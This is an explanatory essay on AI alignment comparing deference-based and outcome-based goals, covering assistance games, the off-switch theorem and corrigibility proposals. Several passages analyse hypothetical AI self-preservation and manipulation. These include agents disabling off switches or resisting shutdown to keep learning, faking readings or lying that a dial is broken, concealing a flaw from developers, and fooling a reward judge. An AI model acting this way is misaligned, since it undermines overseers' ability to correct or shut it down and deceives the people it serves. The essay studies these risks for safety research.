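# Are deference-based goals more robust to specification errors than outcome-based goals?

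## Two kinds of goal and three ways of getting them wrong

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designers can give it an outcome-based goal, which names a state of the world to bring about, or a deference-based goal, which directs it to do what other people want or instruct. Designers make mistakes with both, and AI safety researchers disagree about which kind of goal does less harm when they do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so in practice agents pursue something other than what their designers meant. This difference between the intended goal and the actual one is called a specification error.

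### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a goal by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. (Machine-learning researchers usually speak of a reward function, which does much the same job.) An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to. It therefore multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action produces it, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

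EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

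The same entry then changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Designers who rank every outcome correctly can still get the wrong behaviour from an agent if they misjudge how much better one outcome is than another. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't affect which action scores highest. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking. If the original utilities are multiplied by −1, taking the umbrella scores −5 and leaving it scores −4, so an agent that maximises expected utility leaves the umbrella behind.

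### Outcome-based and deference-based goals

Suppose an assistant controls the heating in Alice's room, and its designers tell it to "keep the room at 20 degrees". This goal could be written as U = −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature. The highest score is 0, and the score falls as the temperature moves away from 20. The goal is outcome-based because it scores states of the world by a fixed rule, whatever anyone wants or says later. If Alice gets a fever and would like the room at 23, a room at 20 still gets the highest score.

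Now suppose the designers say "keep the room as Alice likes it". The formula becomes U = −(T − θ)², where θ is the temperature Alice prefers. This is a deference-based goal, one whose content depends on what other agents prefer, approve or instruct. Alice is the principal, the person whose preferences or instructions the agent is meant to follow. When her preference changes from 20 to 23 degrees, the score of a 20-degree room falls from 0 to −9 without anyone reprogramming the agent.

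A goal can mention a person without being deference-based. "Maximise the hours in which the microphone picks up Alice laughing" is about Alice, but the rule is fixed, and she cannot change it by objecting.

### Three forms of deference

An agent may try to maximise the preferences it infers. The usual formal model is the assistance game, in which human and agent share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ, updates those probabilities as it watches the human, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose it thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer 18 or 22. Holding the room at 20 loses 4 points, while choosing 18 or 22 loses either 0 or 16, an average of 8, so the agent holds 20. Asking Alice would reduce the expected loss to 0, which gives the agent a reason to ask. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein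 and colleagues (2025) count this incentive among the main attractions of assistance games.

Chatbot developers mostly optimise a reward model instead. Human raters compare pairs of responses, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the network scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospect on a paper about assistance games, dates RLHF's victory to 2022. The version that won was much cruder than the theory, with no human acting alongside the agent and no explicit account of people's uncertainty about what they like. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, it also discourages clarifying questions, because the training rewards single answers that raters score highly.

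An agent may also be corrigible, meaning that it accepts shutdown and correction without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. A corrigible heating assistant stops when Alice says stop, even if it estimates that she would be happier with the radiator on. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates corrigibility from submissiveness, because a submissive agent would obey even a stranger, not just its legitimate principals.

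An agent that infers preferences will not necessarily accept correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a robot inferring goals by a standard method can start out so confident of the wrong goal that nothing the human does next will stop it from finishing the wrong job. Their remedy is a robot that reads human actions as deliberate hints, and they prove that it works for a certain class of problems.

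### When a reward model becomes a fixed target

Developers train a reward model on human judgments, but they usually stop updating it before they train the agent against it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, describes it as "trained, frozen, and used as an optimization target". After that, changes in what people want no longer affect the score an output receives. Imagine that a manufacturer asks 500 residents to rate rooms at various temperatures, fits a curve that peaks at 21, and ships the curve with every heater. Even if Alice dislikes 21, the curve still gives it the highest score. By the definitions above, the heater has an outcome-based goal, even though that goal was learned from people's ratings. Marklund and colleagues classify such cases in the same way. Their results on fixed objectives cover rewards learned from human choices as well as rewards written in code.

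A frozen reward model can still take Alice's latest request as an input and give high scores to outputs that comply with it. An assistant trained this way may follow instructions very well. But the standard for compliance is fixed, so if that standard is wrong about what "warmer" means, her complaints won't change it.

Freezing a learned reward model can do measurable harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second model on its labels, and optimised against the second. Raising the second model's score too far can lower the gold-standard score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that true performance typically improves for a while and then often begins to fall, although the learned model's score almost always keeps improving.

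Spizzirri thinks retraining would not help much, because each round only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, which the agent then optimises for until the next round. He extends this criticism to assistance games, which he thinks rest on a fixed and probably false assumption that a person has a utility function to be estimated. Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful about an objective that keeps updating while the agent works, because the designer can comment on what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. For robustness specifically, Spizzirri's criticism of assistance games seems too sweeping. An agent with a fixed procedure for learning θ still changes course when Alice objects, provided the procedure can register the objection, whereas a heater with a frozen curve does not.

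### What the designers of a deferential agent must still specify

Designers who choose the goal "as Alice likes it" still have to make at least three decisions themselves, and they can get each of them wrong.

Designers of a deference-based goal have to define the principal. Alice may have a flatmate who feels the cold and a landlord who pays for the gas. For AI agents in commercial use, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties whose claims may conflict, and treats choosing among them as a matter of governance as much as engineering.

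They also have to decide what counts as a preference. It could be what Alice says, what she does, or what she would choose after thinking it over. RLHF in effect treats approval as preference, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people can approve of actions that are bad for them. Alice may also have no settled preference. The paper behind *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* dealt with people who discover whether they like something, such as durian, only by trying it. Similarly, Alice may not know whether she can work at 18 degrees until she has spent an afternoon at that temperature.

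Finally, they have to decide how the agent should infer preferences from evidence. They do this by specifying a human model, the agent's assumptions about how a person's preferences produce that person's choices and feedback. A common assumption is that people usually choose what is best for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an accurate human model essential and warn that an assistant with a wrong model of how people communicate could perform poorly with real users.

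### Sign errors, mislearned preferences and manipulation

A *sign error* makes the agent seek what it was meant to avoid, or confuse approval with disapproval. If someone drops the minus sign from −(T − 20)², the agent's reward increases as the temperature moves away from 20. With a heater that can hold the room anywhere from 10 to 35 degrees, it heats the room to 35. The deference-based goal can have a sign error in two places. The agent may correctly infer what Alice likes and aim for the opposite, or it may try to please her but take "I'm boiling" as praise. The difference matters for correction because, in the second case, each complaint about the heat leads the agent to make the room hotter.

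A *mislearned preference* is a wrong estimate of what the principal wants, drawn from behaviour or feedback. For example, many people turn a thermostat up to 25 because they believe the room will then reach 20 faster. If Alice does this, and the agent models her as setting the dial to the temperature she wants, it concludes that she likes 25, and more data of the same kind only makes it more confident. In principle, any behaviour is consistent with the sensible pursuit of some preference, a bias unrelated to preference, or a mixture of the two, so the agent needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself. Outcome-based goals can contain similar errors, since the designers may have chosen their figure of 20 by watching dials. But they make that mistake once, during design, while a deferential agent can go on making new ones.

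A *manipulation incentive* is a gain, by the agent's own measure, from changing what people want, believe or report. An agent scored on Alice's ratings could fake the thermometer display, or ask for a rating just after she has come in from the snow. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this objection against RLHF, in which a fooled rater still gives a good score. They argue that assistance games remove the incentive because the reward depends on the true θ and feedback is only evidence of it. That leaves open what happens if the agent can change θ itself, say by persuading Alice to prefer 16 degrees, which takes less heating. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that builds emotional rapport with its users, who then consent to things they would otherwise have refused. The agent with the fixed target of 20 gains nothing from Alice's good opinion in itself, but it does gain if she leaves the dial alone,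 so it might tell her that the dial is broken.

### Measures of robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is the loss from a small error. Suppose Alice prefers 20 degrees. She loses 4 points an hour if the fixed target is 22, and 16 if it is 24. The deferential agent makes a wrong assumption about her habits, and it is harder to say what an equally small error would be there, because degrees and habits have no common unit. Any claim that one kind of goal tolerates small errors better therefore depends on how one measures the errors.

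Another measure is the chance that people notice the error and correct it. If that chance is p in every hour, the error lasts 1/p hours on average, and an hourly loss of L adds up to L/p. Alice might put up with 22 degrees for a long time. If p = 0.05, the error lasts 20 hours on average, and at 4 points an hour she loses 80 points. If the agent believes she likes 25, she loses 25 points an hour but complains soon. With p = 0.5 she loses 50 points in total, so the bigger error does less damage. This assumes that people can still change the goal after they notice the error. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular flaw in a fixed objective once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible flaws to rule out beforehand.

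A goal can also be judged by its worst case. For Alice, that is 35 degrees, at 225 points an hour, with an agent that hides the reading or takes her protests as encouragement, so that p is close to zero. This case may count for almost nothing in an average over likely errors, but it may be nearly all that matters to someone concerned about catastrophe. A goal that does well on one of these measures can therefore do badly on another.

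### Four positions

One group of researchers would make agents uncertain about what people want, which gives the agents a reason to wait for evidence from human behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to an agent that can disable its own off switch. Max Harms proposes to make accepting correction the agent's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that any other goal, even "make the world good", gives an agent reasons to resist shutdown. A third approach gives the agent some other goal and adds a rule that deference takes priority over it. This approach grew out of the shutdown problem, the difficulty of getting an agent with another goal to let people switch it off. A fourth gives the agent a narrow goal that doesn't refer to human preferences and extends little beyond its task. Spizzirri has doubts about fixed goals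 but considers them often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside.

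## Deference that comes from uncertainty about what people want

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that agents resist correction because they are certain of their goals. An agent that takes its fixed reward function for granted has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't score well once it is switched off. The researchers propose leaving the agent unsure what people want. If a person then reaches for the switch, the agent has reason to think she has seen something wrong with its plan.

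### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its formal definition, under the name CIRL, short for the paper's title. The game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
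- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, of which only the human observes the true one;
- a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share, where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two players' actions;
- a prior, the probability of each starting state and θ before play begins, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

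At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen so far. The two players do best with the pair of policies that maximises

J = E[ Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

the expected sum of discounted rewards. In the heating example, r is −(T − θ)². The robot doesn't take over Alice's desires. If it learns from her mornings that she likes coffee, it makes coffee for her and wants none itself.

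The human teaches and the robot learns without being told to, because both gain from it. In the same paper's example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human were working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

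Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history of play. Whether it defers at a given moment therefore depends on what it believes at that moment.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to one decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and only she knows U. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for her response, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Both players share the following payoffs.

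| Robot's move | Human presses the off switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In this game, deferring means proposing an action and waiting for the human to decide. A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch.

**Theorem 1.** If the human is rational, deferring has at least as high an expected value as either other move. If the robot also thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring has a strictly higher expected value than both.

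*Proof.* When the robot defers, the payoff is U if U is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is the larger of U and 0 in every case. Acting pays U and switching off pays 0, and neither is ever more than the larger of the two. The same order therefore holds for the expected values. Compared with acting, deferring gains whatever the human saves by blocking bad actions. Compared with switching off, it gains whatever the good actions are worth. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of these two gains:

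Δ = min{ E[−U given U < 0] × P(U < 0), E[U given U > 0] × P(U > 0) }

If the robot gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0, both terms are positive, and so is Δ. ∎

Russell illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking, an example that Sven Neth retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). Alice's AI assistant, Rob, has to decide whether to book her an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from the 40% of cases in which she says no and avoids an average loss of 20.

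The Berkeley argument is strongest when it concerns errors in the agent's estimate of what people want. Suppose Alice would hate the hotel and the booking is really worth −30 to her. An agent with a fixed goal that scores the hotel at 10 books it, and she loses 30 points. Rob has the same estimate but is unsure of it, so it asks first, and Alice refuses and loses nothing. Rob's designers could get her preferences wrong as long as they left Rob some doubt about them, and a little doubt is enough for the theorem. Rob also has no reason to switch itself off, since asking is better than that too.

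The argument depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning struck the switch at random, and the robot survived with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which can't exceed the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with earlier work on the shutdown problem by Nate Soares and others, which could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a person's request to shut down changes what the agent expects to happen if it carries on, so an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying and avoiding the request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game by attaching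 a shutdown instruction to each act.

### How confidence and human error weaken the incentive

The theorem guarantees that the incentive is positive, but it can be tiny. Neth considers a second hotel, whose value Rob thinks is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Rob is now 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. The bookings she would approve are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but gains only half a point, compared with 8 points before.

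If Alice's time and attention are worth more than half a point per question, they outweigh the small gain from asking, and Rob does better to book without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the assumptions behind the theorem, describes a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up each mug or touches each cushion. The robot would hardly ever do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. An assistant that takes into account the time and attention its questions require will sometimes act without asking.

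Human error has a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her response becomes a coin toss. With β = 10, Alice approves a booking that would cost her 10 points about 27% of the time, and one that would cost her 40 points about 2% of the time. In the first hotel case, this lowers the value of asking from 18 to about 16.5, still well above the 10 for booking. In the second it lowers it from 40.5 to about 39.5, and Rob books without asking. Alice is equally erratic in both cases. The difference is that Rob was more confident in the second.

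For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper proves that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she is more likely to approve an action the more valuable it is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term shrinks as the robot grows more certain, and a robot that is completely certain of U has good reason to defer only if the human never makes a mistake. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly certain what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off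 switch.

Although an overconfident agent is hard to correct, designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but past a certain point it made the agent less useful, and the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

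### Neth's two objections

Neth argues that the theorem needs assumptions that real agents may not satisfy, including that they value learning. The theorem resembles a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing, if it maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. Agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also turn it down. Even an agent that maximises expected utility may refuse free information if it suspects that it will update badly, and that suspicion could be justified, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

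Designers could reply that they will build agents that maximise expected utility. Neth answers that many people are averse to risk and might want their assistants to share that aversion. This objection alone gives little indication of how often an agent would refuse to ask, which depends on how much risk the agent tolerates and how badly it expects to update.

His other objection can be put into numbers. Rob may misread Alice's answer, or she may say something she doesn't mean, perhaps out of politeness. Let ε be the probability that Rob receives "no" when she would like the second hotel, and also the probability that it receives "yes" when she wouldn't. There is a 90% chance that she would like it, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she wouldn't, in which case it is worth −5. The value of deferring is therefore

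0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is better only if 41ε < 0.5, so ε must be below about 1.2%, which is the threshold Neth reports. With ε = 2%, the formula gives deferring a value of 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68, consistent with Neth's statement that it is worth slightly less than 40.

At an error rate of 2%, Rob doesn't gain by listening either. After a "no", there is still about a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel. Booking gains 45 if she would and loses 5 if she wouldn't, so its expected value is about 2.8, and Rob would book anyway if it were free to ignore her. Good's theorem still holds, since listening never makes Rob worse off, but it doesn't give Rob a reason to obey.

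How worrying the 1.2% is depends on the example and the kind of error. In the first hotel case, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until the error rate ε reaches about 31%. Neth also assumes that Alice is as likely to make a mistake when she has a lot to lose as when she has little. If her mistakes follow the noisy-choice formula, Rob should ask about the second hotel as long as she gets less than roughly 8% of her answers wrong, because most of those mistakes do her little harm. But for any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which Rob should not defer, by making Rob more confident.

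Neth accepts that Rob is being rational when it ignores Alice in such cases, but points out that its beliefs about her might not be accurate. If they are, Alice would lose 0.32 points on average if Rob obeyed her at an error rate of 2%. But suppose that the booking is really worth anything from −40 to 60 to people like Alice, and that the designers mistakenly gave Rob the range from −10 to 90. Rob books without asking, which is worth 10 on average. With the same 2% error rate, asking would have been worth about 17.5. The designers avoided specifying Alice's preferences by giving Rob a prior over them, but a mistake in that prior still led to a worse result for her.

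In another of Russell's examples, an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system is confident enough that people would accept this, and suspects that their answer might mislead it, it goes ahead without asking. Neth doesn't think it is enough for an agent to defer nearly always, since a single failure could be irreversible. He concludes that anyone who hopes to prove that agents are safe faces a dilemma, because the interesting theorems rest on strong assumptions and describe agents that may never exist, and very little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to cover real agents.

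In Neth's example, Rob at least knows how often Alice's answers mislead it. Errors in an agent's model of the human can do more harm than noise the agent knows about. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such errors can remove the incentive to defer altogether.

### When the agent has more than one decision to make

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that stays on can't use the time to learn. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. On the first round the robot proposes one of them, and the human tells it to shut off. If this were the only round, the robot would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for a round, and then propose the other action, which might be worth something.

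The post's fix is to let the human answer "wait" as well as "off". She says "wait" when the proposal is bad but another action might be good. If she is rational and still says "off", the robot can conclude that none of its actions is worth taking, so it has nothing to gain by staying on. Even without this fix, the failure is fairly mild, because the robot disobeys by doing nothing and asking again, not by carrying out the plan she rejected. But the example shows that an agent may have an incentive to stay on to learn.

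### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this approach fails because an agent that defers because people know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can from them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of it in their own paper. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's response. They warn that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself.

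Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI system with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer runs for the off switch, so it drops the first theory and considers the other two equally likely. Suppose it scores 1 for making the right product and 0 for making the wrong one. Its expected score is 0.5 if it picks one of the two, and it gets 0.5 for certain if it makes half of each. If it accepts shutdown, people will go on to pursue what they really want. If that would score 0.6 by the system's own measure, the system prefers shutdown to guessing. With a million theories left instead of two, a guess would have an expected score of almost 0, and the system would accept shutdown even if people did quite badly by its measure. So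 far, the example supports Russell's argument that a system uncertain about what people want will let them switch it off.

Yudkowsky adds that the system can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right, and then make the right product. If it loses 0.1 by doing this, it still scores 0.9, which is better than 0.6. Because it can predict this outcome, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

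This would do little harm if one of the three theories were true. If people wanted yellow staples, the system would make them, and it would be right that shutdown would leave people worse off. The danger is that people want something that isn't on the list. No evidence can lead the system to a theory it initially gave zero probability, so it ends up choosing between paperclips and staples with great confidence.

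In replies that Astral Codex Ten published along with Yudkowsky's answers, Russell says that an agent could become certain of something so bad only if its designers gave it a prior that ruled out nearly everything people want. With a broad prior, he says, the agent would get closer and closer to the truth, acting cautiously and asking permission on the way. He doesn't think it has to reach the truth exactly. If the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, he expects people to get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve without help.

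Russell also applies the off-switch theorem to Yudkowsky's extra option, which is to keep running and observing. This is itself an action, and people may have reasons to object to it, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line. If there is any chance that they would object, the agent should propose the action and wait for an answer. Russell sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

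Yudkowsky answers that an agent will stop learning when more evidence isn't worth the resources needed to get it, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the theories that remain. He expects that average to be far from human values for any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. He accepts that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and that looking for one is progress. An agent with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off, so if the programmers had left out a line of code, they couldn't add it later.

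Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if this could happen, and Russell's works otherwise. Uncertainty about preferences protects people against specification errors that the agent can discover by watching and asking. If Rob wrongly thinks that Alice likes expensive hotels, she can tell it so. But if the mistake is in the rule Rob uses to interpret what she says, it will interpret her objections by the same faulty rule. Uncertainty is still useful if Yudkowsky is right, because an agent with a fixed goal offers no protection against either mistake, but the protection lasts only while the agent still has something to learn.

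How long the agent stays uncertain depends partly on whether people's preferences change. In the formal definition above, θ never changes, so the agent can eventually finish learning it. Real preferences do change, and an assistant that learned Alice's taste in hotels five years ago would need to ask again. This gives the assistant a continuing reason to pay attention to her, but not a reason to accept shutdown, because it has to stay on to keep learning.

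### From small games to Minecraft

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone knew how to build such an agent. Astral Codex Ten had reported the view that modern training methods leave no obvious place to insert uncertainty about a person's goals. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning. He pointed to DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a traditional search through possible moves. Yudkowsky conceded that such systems can pursue well-defined goals in an artificial environment that the programmers fully understand.

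Progress was slow even in artificial environments. To solve an assistance game, the robot has to plan while keeping track of how each action might change its belief about θ, and the computation required grows very quickly. Before 2025, researchers mostly worked with small grid worlds and about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled this up to a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in an environment based on Minecraft. The human sees the plan of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can't see the plan, but it can also place and break blocks. Both score a point for every correct change and lose one for every wrong one.

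PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly helped. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly makes mistakes, so it learns to do nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but this small change meant that the two players no longer shared a goal. The researchers warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

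Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero. A neural network predicts the hidden plan and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose a move. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and reduced the human's actions only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the rest itself.

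This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can make an assistant useful and responsive in a complicated setting. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a player's correction in Minecraft helps the assistant score more points, whereas a shutdown order would stop it from scoring. The game also fits Yudkowsky's concession, because the programmers know exactly what a block is and how to check whether it is in the right place.

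Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. Because the judge would know the task, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user hasn't noticed. But the assistant could still get rewarded for fooling the judge, so the judge's errors would become specification errors in the assistant.

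### Guarantees for learning to assist

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked for a method that provably works, and designed a robot that reads human actions as hints about the goal. It doesn't have to plan over many steps, because in the class of games they study, a single well-chosen action can reveal the goal. The robot first models a person who acts as if she were alone, and a simple robot that learns from watching her. It then models a second person who chooses her actions to inform that simple robot, and interprets the real human's actions as if they came from this second person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that further rounds of this reasoning are unnecessary in these games.

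*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people whose preferences change. In each of T rounds, the human has new preferences, θ, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The two start with no common language, so they must work out what the human's actions mean as they go. Assistance regret is how far their total reward falls short of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

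They give efficient algorithms for both players that guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total over T rounds, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as about √T. For example, if the best pair of policies would earn 0.8 per round, the algorithms guarantee an average of about 0.51 over a long enough period. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 per round without the shared code and 0.01 with it. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 1 − 1/e unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution.

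"Optimal" in the title therefore means the best guarantee an efficient algorithm can give, and a particular pair of players may do much better than 63%. The guarantee also has conditions that would be hard to meet outside the model. The human's sequence of preferences has to be fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence what she will want later. She has to choose her actions with an algorithm designed for the purpose. The assistant also has to see the true reward at the end of every round, so Alice's heating assistant would have to know how comfortable she really was, not just what she said.

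## Accepting correction as the goal itself

A robot in an assistance game may stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn about what people want. Other researchers want agents to accept correction for its own sake. Such an agent would stop when Alice says stop even if it already knew all her preferences. Its designers could also be wrong about most of what she wants, as long as she could still correct it.

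### Christiano's basin of attraction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2017 post *Corrigibility* that accepting correction is a goal that tolerates some error. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, stay informed and keep control of his resources. His proposed agent serves its overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to correct it. It turns off when she presses the button because she wants it off. It can predict that she wants this, and that she would object to lies, without knowing much about her other values.

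An agent could instead pursue its overseer's long-term values and accept correction only as a means to them. Christiano says that if the agent had those values slightly wrong, it and the overseer would become adversaries. He thinks assistance games carry the same risk, because the agent's model of the person will inevitably contain errors.

Christiano's main argument concerns AI systems that help to design their successors. An agent usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted copy of Alice's, it passes the distortion on. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share Alice's actual preferences, and it needs only a rough knowledge of her to infer that she would want a better approximation. Each generation should therefore come closer to what she wants, and the designers only have to start close enough for this to begin. Christiano calls the set of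 good starting points a broad basin of attraction. He compares the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

He also noted that certain tiny changes to a mind would still be disastrous, so designers have to make sure that the likely changes are harmless. He added that a system that learns corrigibility through training can fail in unfamiliar situations, as with anything else it learns.

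### An agent with only one goal

Max Harms turned the idea into a proposal called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), in a series of posts that opens with *0. CAST* (2024). He disagrees with Christiano about where corrigibility should come from, and wants it to be the agent's only ultimate goal. Suppose developers train an agent to satisfy human preferences, and it ends up valuing happiness too highly. A corrigible agent would tell them about the flaw, but this agent has a reason to keep quiet, because the developers would then fix the flaw and the future would contain too little happiness by the agent's own measure.

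Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe a purely corrigible model as one that aims to empower its principal to understand, guide, modify and control it. It accepts shutdown and new goals, volunteers information about its reasoning and possible flaws, and seeks advice before doing anything irreversible. In one of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the principal. It does this because she can still warm the food later if she left the door open on purpose, but she can't undo the spoilage if she left it open by mistake. In another, she orders an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure, because the agent is pursuing something other than her ability to control it.

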